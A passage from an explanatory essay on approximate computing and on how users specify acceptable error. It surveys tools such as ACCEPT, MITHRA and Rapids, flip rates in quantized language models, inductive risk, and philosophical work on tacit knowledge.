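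One example is a program that finds the edges of objects in a photograph. The final image must differ from the exact one by less than 10%, measured as the root-mean-square difference between pixels. Inside the program, fewer than 35% of the conversions from colour to grey may be off by more than 90%. A later step, which estimates how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel, may be wrong up to 25% of the time, by any amount.

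A programmer could choose the limit on the final image by looking at some pictures. It's much less clear how anyone would choose 35% and 90% for the grey conversion, which no viewer sees. Park and colleagues regard such limits as a record of the programmer's knowledge of the application, and a programmer with that knowledge can use them. But in general, the further a limit is from the final result, the less a person's sense of what is acceptable helps in setting it.

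### Letting a compiler spend the budget

ACCEPT is a compiler that takes a single limit on error in the final output and chooses approximations that stay within it. The programmer first labels the data that may be approximate, and all other data stays exact. The compiler rejects code in which approximate data would affect exact data, unless the programmer explicitly allows it at that point.

Programmers do some of the labelling in response to the compiler's log, which lists the changes the compiler considered and whatever prevented each one. In streamcluster, a program that groups similar data points, the log showed that a single unlabelled variable kept the compiler from perforating a loop. The programmers looked at the code, saw that the variable added up weights and had little effect on the algorithm, and labelled it approximate. The next log listed the loop as one the compiler could perforate.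 The programmers did not have to predict which variable would need a label, because the log identified the one that was blocking the change.

The programmer also writes a quality metric, a short script that reads the outputs of two runs and returns an error between 0.0, for identical outputs, and 1.0, for completely different ones. The programmer decides what "completely different" means.

ACCEPT then tests each possible change alone. These changes, which Sampson and colleagues call *relaxations*, include perforating a loop and removing a lock, code that makes parallel parts of a program wait for one another. Like the earlier loop perforation tool, ACCEPT discards any relaxation that crashes the program, saves no time or causes too much error. If a perforated loop passes, ACCEPT also tries skipping more of its repetitions.

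Combining the survivors is harder. Streamcluster has 23 sites where a relaxation could apply, and if each is either on or off, there are 2²³, or about 8.4 million, combinations. Sampson and colleagues treat the choice as a *knapsack problem*, in which someone with a limited weight allowance has to pack the most valuable set of items. The weight of a relaxation is its error, and its value is

1 − 1/speedup

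A relaxation's value is the share of the original running time it saves, so a speedup of 2 saves half the time. Sampson and colleagues assume that the errors of different relaxations add, and that their time savings combine in a similar way. The tool ranks the relaxations by value per unit of error and applies them in that order until it reaches the error budget.

Suppose a program has four loops that the tool could perforate, and the error budget is 10%. (The numbers are made up.)

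| Loop | Speedup alone | Time saved | Error | Time saved per point of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 1.11 | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| Smoothing | 1.33 | 25% | 4% | 6.25 |
| Matching | 1.43 | 30% | 6% | 5 |
| Drawing | 1.05 | 5% | 4% | 1.25 |

The tool first picks sampling and smoothing, which together add 5% error and save 35% of the time. Matching would raise the error to 11%, which is over the budget, so the tool adds drawing instead, bringing the error to 9% and the saving to 40%. However, the best choice within the budget is smoothing and matching, which add exactly 10% error and save 55% of the time. The tool misses this pair because it picks sampling first, for saving the most time per point of error, and the budget left after smoothing is one point too small for matching.

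A developer could try all 16 combinations of four loops, but 23 sites have far too many combinations to test, while the ranking takes almost no time. Because the ranking relies on simplifying assumptions, ACCEPT repeats the selection with a range of error budgets and runs the resulting combinations to measure their actual speed and error. In the example, a budget of 11% would select the first three loops, which are predicted to cut running time by 65%. If some of their errors cancel and the measured error is 9.5%, the developer gets a program that is nearly three times as fast and meets the original limit.

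Errors often don't add. If one relaxation makes every price 3% too high and another makes every price 3% too low, adding the errors predicts 6%, but the actual error is about 0.1%. Adding can also underestimate the error. A program that reads two sensors and needs only one of them can lose either without any error, but can't lose both. Running the combination would reveal an underestimate. It would reveal an overestimate only if the tool happened to try that combination, so assuming that errors add can make the program slower than necessary even when it doesn't harm quality. Baek and Chilimbi mention the same difficulty with combined approximations, and their system handles it by adjusting the program while it runs.

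### What the search found

For streamcluster, ACCEPT tried 14 combinations instead of more than 8 million. It examined 66 versions of the program, including the tests of single relaxations, and kept the seven with the best available trade-offs. Tuning a program of this kind took four minutes on average on a cluster of 20 machines. Across the nine programs that Sampson and colleagues tested, the fastest versions with an error below 10% ran 1.3 to 17.4 times as fast as the originals. The researchers used separate inputs for tuning and for the final measurements.

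The tool gives the developer a set of trade-offs rather than a single answer. For canneal it found 11 versions, ranging from an error of 1.5% with a speedup of 1.1 to an error of 15.3% with a speedup of 1.7, which cuts running time by about 41%. The best version with an error under 10% had a speedup of 1.3, which cuts running time by about 23%. A developer who insists on the customary 10% limit therefore gives up a good deal of speed, so it's worth considering whether the routing has to be that good.

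For fluidanimate, which simulates fluid motion, the threshold hardly matters. The fastest version perforated nine loops, removed two locks and ran 9.4 times as fast, with an error below 0.00001%, which would be acceptable under any sensible threshold. Choosing an exact threshold is only worth the effort if the available versions fall on both sides of the thresholds a person might plausibly choose, and developers can't know that until they see the versions. They can therefore save work by writing the metric first, letting the tool search, and choosing the threshold afterwards.

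The tool can't make up for a poor metric in the same way. One of the nine programs, a version of Blackscholes, ran 10.2 times as fast with a mean relative error of 4.3%. Venkatagiri and colleagues warn about this kind of average. The mean could be 4.3% because every price is off by 4.3%, or because one price in 23 is off by 100% and the rest are exact. A trader might use the first set of prices for a rough estimate, but the second could be dangerous for almost any purpose.

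### Other forms of guarantee

ACCEPT takes its labels from an earlier system, *EnerJ*, in which Sampson, Dietl and colleagues extended Java with separate types for approximate and exact data. They proved that approximate data can't affect exact data unless the programmer permits it at a marked point. This separation matters because a few wrong pixels may not spoil a picture, but a small error in the file format can make the file unreadable.

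The labels determine where errors can occur but don't limit how large they can be. EnerJ guarantees nothing about approximate values. When Sampson and colleagues simulated hardware that saved energy by making occasional mistakes, some programs produced nearly perfect output even at the most aggressive setting, while others, with labels chosen in the same way, lost a lot of quality at the medium setting. To measure this, they still had to write a quality metric for each program.

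Reliability specifications set a numerical limit on how often errors may happen. *Verifying Quantitative Reliability for Programs That Execute on Unreliable Hardware* (Carbin, Misailovic and Rinard, 2013) presents Rely, a language for reasoning about the probability that a program gives the correct result. A programmer might require a probability of at least 99%. If the result depends on 10,000 operations and each fails with probability at most one in a million, the chance that any of them fails is at most 10,000 × 1/1,000,000, or 1%, so the program meets the requirement.

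This is also an error budget, and here it is safe to add the separate chances of failure. The chance that at least one failure occurs is never more than their sum, even if the failures are related. ACCEPT's error scores lack this property, so it has to run its combinations, while Rely can analyze them in advance.

Requiring exact results would be too strict for most approximate programs, so *Chisel* (Misailovic, Carbin and colleagues) distinguishes between accuracy, which is the distance from the exact result, and reliability, which is the probability that the result is accurate enough. The system tries to reduce the energy used by a small, heavily used part of a program while meeting requirements for both. *Chisel* reports energy savings of 8.7% to 19.8% on five applications. These are modest compared with some of ACCEPT's speedups, though the hardware and measurements differ too much for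 a direct comparison.

A guarantee based on reasoning needs more input from the programmer. According to *Towards Statistical Guarantees in Controlling Quality Tradeoffs for Approximate Acceleration* (Mahajan, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues, 2016), Rely users must mark every approximate variable and operation and state the reliability and range of the input data. Mahajan and colleagues consider it intractable to guarantee the quality of complex programs on every input, and built MITHRA, a system that offers a statistical guarantee instead.

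MITHRA works with an accelerator, a piece of hardware that quickly approximates one function of a program. At most about a fifth of the output values have large errors. MITHRA tries to predict from the inputs which cases will go badly, and sends those to the original, exact code. It can't find them by comparing the two results, because running the exact code every time would cancel the savings.

To decide how cautious this prediction should be, MITHRA sets a limit on the accelerator's error in a single use and runs the program on sample inputs, using the exact result wherever the error exceeds the limit. It counts how many final outputs are good enough, then tightens the limit if there are too few and loosens it if there are more than enough. The programmer states what is acceptable in the final output, and the tool derives the limit for each step, so nobody has to choose a limit for a step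 that nobody sees, as a person did in the grey conversion.

In the main test, the programmer allowed a quality loss of up to 5%, and 235 of 250 new inputs stayed within that limit. Mahajan and colleagues conclude from this, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of unseen inputs will do so. The programs ran 2.5 times as fast on average.

A stricter promise requires many more samples. If only 90% of inputs would pass, the chance that 29 randomly chosen ones all pass is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. So 29 passes out of 29 support the claim that at least 90% of inputs pass, with 95% confidence. Raising the claim to 99% takes 299 passes out of 299. The calculation assumes that later inputs resemble the samples, so choosing the samples is part of stating the criterion. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that whether people should accept guarantees of this kind is still debated.

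The table compares what each of the five systems could establish about the same portfolio of option prices. The limits for Rely and Chisel are invented.

| System | What the programmer supplies | What one would then know about the prices |
|---|---|---|
| EnerJ | Labels on data | Errors in prices can't spread to exact data, such as the number of options, without permission. A price can be wrong by any amount. |
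| Rely | Labels, facts about the incoming data, a required probability | Each price is exactly right with a probability of at least 99%. |
| Chisel | A required probability and an error limit | Each price is within 5 cents with a probability of at least 99%. |
| MITHRA | A metric, a limit, a success rate, a confidence level, sample inputs | With 95% confidence, the mean relative error is at most 5% in at least 90% of portfolios. |
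| ACCEPT | Labels, a metric, a limit, sample inputs | The mean relative error was below the limit on the portfolios tested. |

Several of these guarantees allow results that a trader would refuse, so a guarantee with more numbers in it isn't necessarily closer to what a person would accept. In a portfolio of 4,096 options, the Chisel requirement allows an average of about 41 prices to be off by more than 5 cents, with no limit on the size of those errors. MITHRA's guarantee does not limit the error in any single price, or in the worst tenth of portfolios.

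### How much work it was to state the criterion

The quality metrics for ACCEPT took little code. Some programs already contained a way to assess their output, and the longest script written for the others had 54 lines. The programmers included three undergraduates who were beginners in C and C++ and new to approximate computing. Labelling the data was probably more work, at least for the large programs. A video encoder of about 22,000 lines needed 300 labels marking data as approximate, and another 69 marking points where approximate data could affect exact data.

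Even short scripts can be wrong. One was too permissive because it ignored certain missing values in the output. Suppose a program should print ten numbers, but an approximate version prints only six, each 1% off. A script that averages only the numbers it finds returns an error of 1%. If each missing number counts as completely wrong, the error is 40.6%. In their work on EnerJ, Sampson and colleagues avoided a similar problem by giving an invalid number the maximum error of 1.

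This kind of mistake is especially bad when a tool searches for fast versions of a program, because skipping part of the work saves time. The programmers noticed the faulty script only because ACCEPT reported suspiciously low errors for some versions. They used a rough, unwritten idea of how large the errors should be to catch a mistake in their written criterion.

Three circumstances kept the effort of stating what was acceptable low. The outputs had a definite structure, such as a list of numbers or a grid of pixels, so a script could match each value with its counterpart. The original program provided a reference output for any input. And the developers could use each script many times. For streamcluster, one script scored 66 versions of the program. Because the script also did the checking, C was close to zero. S was also small and N was large, so under the cost rule the conditions for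 delegation were close to ideal.

The 54 lines also exclude the effort of choosing a quality criterion, which every system here takes as an input. *Reliability-Aware Optimization of Approximate Computational Kernels with Rely* (2014), a forerunner of Chisel, describes its starting point as a "developer-provided specification". In the experiments, the researchers mostly chose the metrics themselves. The EnerJ researchers call theirs "ad-hoc" and explain that they needed some way to compare programs.

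Researchers can choose quite different quality metrics for the same task. Both EnerJ and MITHRA included experiments on video game code that decides whether two triangles intersect. MITHRA measured the share of wrong answers, which was about 18% when the accelerator handled every case. EnerJ scaled its metric around 50% correct answers, apparently because random guessing would get half of them right. On that scale, the same 18% would be about 35%. Both metrics are easy to program, but neither measures how many wrong collisions a player would tolerate. Finding that out requires asking players or watching them play.

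## How acceptable error depends on the user and the use

Roy, Raghunathan and colleagues (2014) introduce the field in *Approximate Computing* by asking whether 923/21 is greater than 1.75 and whether it is greater than 45.27. Both questions involve the same division, but the second takes more care.

The quotient is about 43.95. Nobody has to work that out to answer the question about 1.75, because twice 21 is only 42, far less than 923. An estimate could be 42 too low, an error of about 96%, and still give the right answer. But 45.27 is only 1.32 above the quotient, so an estimate just over 3% too high gives the wrong answer. Rounding the division to 900/20 gives 45 and the right answer. Rounding it to 920/20 gives 46 and the wrong answer, even though 920 is closer to 923 than 900 is.

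The customary 10% limit is therefore much stricter than one question requires and too loose for the other. The direction of the error matters too. An estimate that is too low can't give the wrong answer about 45.27, however far off it is, but it could still fail a metric that measures only the size of the error.

The tolerable error depends on how far the exact answer lies from the number it is compared with, and nobody knows that distance before doing some of the work. People deal with this by starting with a rough estimate. Since 21 × 40 is 840 and 21 × 50 is 1,050, the quotient lies between 40 and 50, which answers the question about 1.75. One more multiplication, 21 × 45 = 945, shows that the quotient is below 45 and answers the other question. Raghunathan gives a similar example in Purdue University's *'Approximate computing' improves efficiency, saves energy*, comparing 500/21 with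 1, 30 and 23, and remarks that people adjust their effort this way while computers often calculate to the same accuracy every time.

A program could also adjust its effort, but only if it has the number its estimate will be compared with. Users may be able to state some criteria easily by giving that number. Someone who asks an AI what a new kitchen would cost may only want to know whether they can afford one. They would struggle to name a tolerable percentage error, but they can type "I have $30,000" in a few seconds, and that shows how precise the estimate has to be.

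### What 700 people would accept

A photograph usually has no number to compare it with, and people disagree about how bad it can look. In *AXGAMES*, Park, Amaro and colleagues (2016) tried to find out what most people would accept through crowdsourced games. They recruited 700 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge the output of seven programs. Four process images (embossing, compressing, blurring and finding edges), one encodes audio, and two turn printed pages or speech into text.

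Each worker played 30 rounds, ten in each of three games, and bet on their opinions about the loss of quality. In *Pollice Verso*, the question is how much loss the crowd would accept. *WinABatt* adds a trade-off between quality and cost, and *QnA* adds that trade-off and a context in which someone would use the output. These additions make the question more realistic. People have little reason to accept a blurry photograph if they gain nothing from it. They might accept it to save battery power, unless they have to read a street sign in it.

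For each level of quality, Park and colleagues estimated how many users would be satisfied. If 80 out of 100 responses are favourable, the true share in the population could be lower than 80%, so they use the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate a lower bound. The bound is the share p at which a sample would contain 80 or more favourable responses only 5% of the time:

Σ C(100, j) pʲ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed from j = 80 to j = 100

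Here C(100, j) is the number of ways to choose j responses from 100. Solving for p gives 95% confidence that more than 72.28% of users would be satisfied. With 800 favourable responses out of 1,000, the bound would rise to about 77.8%. A sample of 100 would need 96 favourable responses to support a claim that at least 90% of users are satisfied.

The method assumes the responses are independent. But every worker plays ten rounds of each game, so one fussy person can contribute ten unfavourable responses. If the analysis counts rounds rather than people, the bound understates the uncertainty.

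The tolerable loss varied a great deal between programs, so a limit that suits one can be wrong for another even when both use the same metric. To satisfy 90% of users, the blurring program could lose only 2% in quality, but the audio encoder could lose 26%. The customary 10% limit would be five times too loose for the blurred images and less than half of what listeners would accept. Both figures are normalised root-mean-square errors, which measure the numerical difference between two files. The same difference may be obvious to the eye but inaudible to the ear, so the figures don't prove that people are fussier about pictures than about sound.

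The tolerable loss also varies within a single program. Park and colleagues project nine levels for one program, one for each combination of three games and three shares of users (80%, 90% and 99%). As quality declined, the share of satisfied users fell in quite different patterns for images, audio and text. They add that tolerance depends on the input, using pictures of a leopard and an orca as examples. It also depends on the approximation technique, they say, perhaps because two techniques with the same score can leave different kinds of flaws.

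A developer who uses these results still has to decide how many dissatisfied users to accept. At the 90% level, up to one user in ten finds the output unacceptable, and those users may have something in common. If most people want a scanned page for a quick look and a few want to quote from it, those few could be the ones who object. When the developer knows nothing else about a particular user, the share of users who find the output acceptable could serve in the cost rule, but only as a first guess at p, the chance that a result passes.

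### Letting users choose the weights

A system can also let each user adjust the metric. *An Adaptive Application Framework with Customizable Quality Metrics* (Liu, Isaacman and Kremer, 2021) presents Rapids, a system for programs that must work within a limited budget of time or energy. The developer chooses several *sub-metrics*, each of which scores one aspect of quality. For a navigation app, these are screen brightness, location accuracy and the amount of information on the map. The user sets a budget and gives each sub-metric a weight, and Rapids looks for the settings with the highest weighted quality within the budget.

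Their face detection program has two sub-metrics. *Precision* is the share of the detected faces that really are faces, and *recall* is the share of the real faces that the program detects. If p is precision, r is recall and β is the weight on recall divided by the weight on precision, the overall quality is

Q = (1 + β²)pr / (β²p + r)

Suppose the budget allows two versions of the program. (The numbers are invented.)

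| Version | Precision | Recall | Quality with equal weights | Quality if precision counts double | Quality if recall counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 0.735 | 0.851 | 0.648 |
| B | 70% | 85% | 0.768 | 0.726 | 0.815 |

With equal weights, B is slightly better. It is also better for counting a crowd, where missing people is worse than occasionally counting a lamp post as a person. Someone who wants to recognise a particular target may care more about precision, which would make A the better choice.

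Liu and colleagues measure what a user could lose by accepting the default version, with a quantity they call *optimality loss*:

loss = 1 − min Qᵢ(opt) / Qᵢ(optᵢ)

Here Qᵢ is the quality under the user's weights, opt is the best version under equal weights, and optᵢ is the best version under the user's weights. The minimum is over all the sets of weights they consider. In the example, the worst case is the user who cares more about precision. For that user, the default B has a quality of 0.726 and A has 0.851. The ratio is 0.853, so the loss is about 15%.

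(The published formula has "max" instead of "min", which must be a slip. The sets of weights include equal weights, for which the ratio is 1, so the formula as printed would always give a loss of zero. Liu and colleagues describe the result as the maximal loss, which requires the minimum.)

Each weight ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1, which gives 121 combinations for two sub-metrics. The losses were largest when the budget was between 30% and 60% of the maximum. This makes sense because a generous budget allows high quality in every respect and a very small one leaves few options. The weights matter most between these extremes, where improving one sub-metric means giving up some of the other.

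Liu and colleagues report that custom weights improve users' "subjective quality experience value" by 1.76 times on average and by up to 3.59 times. The researchers assumed these weights and collected no user ratings. They doubled the weight of one sub-metric, let Rapids choose new settings, and calculated how much that sub-metric improved. They acknowledge that only a comprehensive user study could link their quality values to what users experience.

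One of the four programs, an image search tool called Ferret, also raises the average considerably. Of its two sub-metrics, coverage, which rises when the tool returns more of the right images, improved by 3.2 times, and ranking, which rises when it puts them in the right order, improved by 3.59 times. The gains for the other three programs ranged from none to 1.62 times and averaged about 1.34 times. The calculation also leaves out what the user gives up. In a test of Ferret at half the budget range, giving more weight to coverage made the ranking worse.

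Liu and colleagues did run a small user study, but on a different question. Fifteen people each attempted six challenges with Ferret. Each challenge set a budget and a target for coverage, ranking or both, and participants had to find settings that met them. They first used controls for coverage and ranking, and then controls for the program's internal settings, such as the number of hash buckets it searches. With the coverage and ranking controls, they needed about a fifth as many steps and chose settings that were 8.3% better on average. They always found a valid setting with these controls, but failed to find one in 2.3% of the challenges, or about two out of 90, with the internal settings.

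The difference in steps is probably too large to be chance, but the study's design limits what we can conclude from it. Everybody used the higher-level controls first, so practice may have helped them with the internal settings later, or fatigue may have slowed them down. The targets were also expressed in terms of coverage and ranking, which favored the controls with those names. And since the researchers supplied the targets, the participants never had to work out what they wanted. The study shows that good controls can make a known criterion much quicker to express, but that is only part of the effort of specifying acceptable error.

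Users can also weight only the criteria the developer has included. Ferret has no control for someone who wants a varied set of pictures rather than the 20 closest matches. The developer rules out some combinations of settings too. The navigation app requires at least 50% brightness for satellite maps because the researchers consider a detailed map useless on a dark screen. That makes sense in daylight, but someone driving at night might prefer a dimmer screen.

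### How much certainty an error's cost demands

Weights show which aspects of quality matter to someone, but not how bad it would be to rely on a wrong result. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued that the seriousness of a possible mistake should affect how much evidence people demand. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. In his example, accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient requires much more confidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective, because an error about the drug could kill people. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

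A simple calculation shows how much the required confidence can vary. If wrongly accepting a claim costs a and wrongly rejecting it costs b, accepting it has the lower expected cost when the probability that it is true exceeds

a / (a + b)

Suppose selling a bad batch of buckles costs $200 and discarding a good one costs $100. The manufacturer should sell the batch if it is more than 67% likely to be good. If releasing a bad batch of a drug costs $10 million and discarding a good one costs $10,000, the required probability is 99.9%. A test that leaves a 5% chance that the batch is bad would be good enough for the buckles but far from adequate for the drug.

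Rudner concluded that scientists have to make value judgments as part of their work. Richard Jeffrey (1956) disagreed in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, arguing that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave it to others to act on them. One hypothesis can bear on many decisions, and an error can do more harm in some than in others, so no single level of confidence suits them all. For example, a laboratory could report that a batch is 97% likely to be pure, and a paint manufacturer and an eye drop manufacturer could each decide whether that is enough.

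Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability accepts the hypothesis that it is correct. Jeffrey answered that being 97% confident of something doesn't involve accepting a further claim about the number. Heather Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists make uncertain choices long before they report anything, which seems a stronger objection. In studies of the chemical dioxin, for instance, pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat liver showed tumours. Counting doubtful slides as tumours risks a false alarm and leaving them out risks missing a danger, and this choice affects every probability later calculated from the data.

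Gregor Betz (*In Defence of the Value Free Ideal*, 2013) argues that scientists can avoid such choices by hedging. If they can't agree on a number, they can give a range or say what follows under each way of counting, weakening the claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. This works well when readers can use the hedged result. For example, ACCEPT gives developers a list of program versions with their speeds and errors, so they can choose one without the tool fixing in advance how much error is acceptable.

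But hedging and extra detail take work, and approximate computing exists to avoid unnecessary work. A program could keep the calculation separate from its use by always returning 43.95 and leaving the comparison to the user, but it would then do the full division even for the question about 1.75. Jeffrey's division of labour is attractive when a result will serve many people with different needs, but when one person needs it for one purpose, finding out the purpose first usually takes less work.

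In *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020), Wendy Parker argues that scientific models should be evaluated by whether they are adequate for a particular purpose. This depends not only on how closely a model matches the world, but also on whether it suits the person using it, the method they use it with and the circumstances. In the case of the navigation app, a satellite map can be perfectly accurate but useless to a driver who can't read it in bright sunlight, while a crude drawing with the right turn marked could be enough.

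Rudner and Parker describe different ways a criterion can depend on its use. The purpose determines which errors matter, and how serious those errors are determines how unlikely they have to be. Someone who asks an AI to summarise a contract may need the deadlines to be right and not care about the wording. How carefully the AI or the person should check the deadlines depends on whether missing one would lead to an apologetic email or a lawsuit. A request that describes the summary precisely but leaves out the stakes doesn't settle how much checking is enough.

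### When accuracy stays the same and the answers change

Developers face this problem when they compress language models through *quantization*, which stores the parameters with fewer bits. They usually judge the compressed model by its accuracy on standard tests. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that a compressed model can be about as accurate as the original while giving different answers. They called a change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, a *flip*. The compressed models were also significantly worse at writing free-form answers.

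Accuracy can hide flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. As *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) explains, the flip rate is the sum of these two kinds of change, while the change in accuracy is their difference. If 15% of answers go from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, although 30% of the answers have flipped.

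Newer measurements show the same pattern. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) compared five models at six levels of precision on four tests. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, one model, Teuken-7B, scored 68.9% before 4-bit compression and 68.7% after it. Most people would ignore that difference, but 4.84% of the model's answers had flipped. That is about 89 of the test's 1,838 questions, and the small drop in accuracy implies that roughly 46 answers went from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right.

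Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, propose measuring *correctness agreement*, the share of questions that both models answer correctly. If the original has accuracy a and the compressed model has accuracy b, the agreement must lie between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

Two models that each score 75% could therefore agree on as few as 50% of the questions or as many as 75%. In the Teuken example, the agreement is about 66.4%, close to the upper limit of 68.7%. Some answers do flip, but far fewer than the accuracy figures would allow.

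Qamar and colleagues also looked at the probabilities that a model gives to each possible next word or word fragment. They use the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|

P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities that the original and the compressed model give to the fragment v. If the original gives "yes" 80% and "no" 20%, and the compressed model gives them 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.2. For Teuken in the same test, the distance was 0.56, so 56% of the probability had moved.

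That sounds much more alarming than a 0.2-point drop in accuracy, but it may exaggerate the harm, because some of the probability could have moved between fragments that lead to the same answer. Qamar and colleagues prove that grouping fragments into answers never increases the distance, and it can reduce it a lot. They also warn that their measures don't establish correctness, safety or the quality that users perceive. The measures track how faithfully one model reproduces another. The original model was wrong on 31% of these questions, so a compressed model that corrected some of those mistakes would count as less faithful.

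An accuracy check would probably miss these changes. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that accuracy dropped by at most 3.1 percentage points across five compressed models, and concluded that a standard evaluation would flag none of them. Most models in these studies have about eight billion parameters or fewer, so the flip rates may not apply to the largest systems.

The flips are probably spread unevenly across the questions. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression did most of its damage where the original model's confidence was already low. If that holds generally, people who mostly ask easy questions may hardly notice the compression, while people who ask difficult ones get a disproportionate share of the flips.

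Whether the flips matter also depends on what someone does with the answers. A shop that uses a model to estimate the share of customer complaints that are about late deliveries could tolerate flips, as long as the errors in each direction roughly cancel. A clinic that has checked 500 standard answers by hand and wants a smaller model to give the same answers could not tolerate them, because about 18 of the 500 would now be wrong if they flipped from right to wrong as often as Teuken's did.

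## Criteria people can apply but cannot state

The shop and the clinic could each say what they needed from a compressed model. Other criteria are tacit, a word that covers at least three situations, each with a different effect on how much effort it takes to state the criterion.

Suppose the director of a small charity asks an AI to edit the opening paragraph of a grant application. Her charity always writes "members" and never "clients", but she has never written this down because everyone in the office knows it. This criterion is merely *unwritten*, and she can state it in ten seconds once she realizes the AI doesn't know it.

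The AI returns a version that opens with a story about one member. She had no opinion about opening with a story, but when she reads this one, she finds it manipulative and wants it removed. This criterion was *unformed* until she had a draft to react to, so she couldn't have stated it in advance, even though it takes little time to state. Some of the work that counts toward S therefore happens while she is checking.

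She also wants the paragraph to be warm without gushing, and she can sort drafts by this criterion in seconds. But when she bans exclamation marks and the word "inspiring", the next draft follows both rules and still gushes. The criterion may be impossible to capture in rules. Spending more time stating it raises p, the chance that a result passes, for a while, but p then levels off well short of certainty.

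Even when people can state their criteria, writing them all down can take a long time. If a writer who asks an AI for a paragraph has 200 small preferences and each takes half a minute to write, the full list takes 100 minutes. Perhaps only three of them matter for that paragraph, and those would take 90 seconds, but she can't tell which three until she sees what the AI gets wrong.

### Is it impossible to say, or only expensive?

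In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." Cyclists keep their balance without being able to say how, and some are entirely wrong about how they do it. Polanyi's explanation is that people who attend to a whole, such as a face, rely on many details they aren't attending to. If they switch their attention to the details, they lose track of the whole, as when a batsman looks at his bat instead of the ball and misses the stroke.

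Recognising a face is more like judging a draft than cycling is. Polanyi points out that a description of a person usually fits millions of others, yet we can pick out someone we know at a glance. The British police of his day had 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but even that likeness was only one clue among others.

Polanyi later put the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* asks whether this means that people can't tell at a particular moment or that they never can. Much of Polanyi's own evidence fits the first, weaker reading. In some experiments he describes, people learned to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables, but named the wrong syllables when asked. The criterion was a short list that the experimenters could have read out, but the people using it had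 no access to it.

Polanyi even gave a rule for cycling. A cyclist who is tipping over at an angle α should steer into a curve whose radius r follows

r ∝ v²/α

where v is the speed. At twice the speed, the same tilt calls for a curve with four times the radius. No cyclist can ride by this formula, but a robot might, and the sociologist Harry Collins concludes that this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that a robot's abilities make no difference to what a cyclist knows. The objection matters for delegation, where the person with the criterion usually has to state it alone. A linguist might be able to work out in a month what makes the director's paragraphs sound warm, but that doesn't help her this afternoon.

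The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) argues in *Knowing How and Knowing That* that applying a rule well can't always consist in following another rule. He imagines a clever chess player who tells a poor one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The poor player memorises them all and still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim suits the position or how to apply it. A further maxim about when to use the others wouldn't help, since he would have to apply that one well too, and so on.

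Philosophers still argue about this regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a reply that people can use what they know without consulting it first. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door without thinking about how doors work. If people can apply a rule that automatically, the regress never starts. Another entry in the encyclopedia, *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, argues that calling the step automatic does not explain why it succeeds.

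Whoever is right, the regress is about applying a rule, and doesn't prove that nobody can state it. Ryle himself thought that one could always, in principle, state the reasons for a skilled person's success. But the regress does imply that every statement of a rule relies to some extent on its reader's ability to apply it, so S depends on who the reader is. "Warm, not gushing" may be all that an experienced colleague needs, but nearly useless to a newcomer. "At most 120 words" requires almost no judgment from the reader, because a simple program can count words.

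Collins came to the subject by studying how scientists copied a new kind of laser. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build one, and found that nobody succeeded from written sources alone. Scientists who copied a working laser made a wire at the top of the device short enough without knowing that its length mattered.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. *Relational* tacit knowledge goes unstated only because someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. Collins thinks people could in principle make the first two kinds explicit, but not the third "as far as we can foresee".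 He adds that some genius may prove him wrong tomorrow.

He puts judgments of acceptability in the collective group. He says machines can do much of a master baker's work but can't judge how far a finished loaf may depart from the ideal. Whether a lopsided loaf is acceptable depends on what people in that place expect of bread, and perhaps on whether the loaf is for a wedding or for toast.

This is the best of the three arguments for a criterion that resists rules, but it applies mainly to a standard that would hold everywhere and stay up to date. A baker who supplies one supermarket could write down a weight range and a limit on burnt crust, and the supermarket might be satisfied for years. Stating a collective criterion for one use may therefore take a lot of work but still be possible. Collins's scheme also has no place for criteria people have not yet formed, because the director had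 no knowledge, tacit or otherwise, about opening with a story.

### Moving the work to the person who knows

When knowledge is expensive to pass on, people can instead do the work where the knowledge already is. Eric von Hippel (1994) argues in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* that this often happens in innovation. He defines the *stickiness* of information as the extra expenditure needed to transfer it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. For a criterion, stickiness is almost the same as S. Tacit information is sticky, but information can also be sticky because there is a lot of it, because the recipient lacks the background to use it, or because its owner charges for it.

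Transferring know-how can be expensive even when everyone cooperates. Von Hippel cites a study by Teece of 26 international technology transfers, in which passing on the know-how accounted for 2% to 59% of total project costs and averaged 19%. These figures cover manufacturing methods and similar knowledge, so they don't measure the cost of explaining what a user wants.

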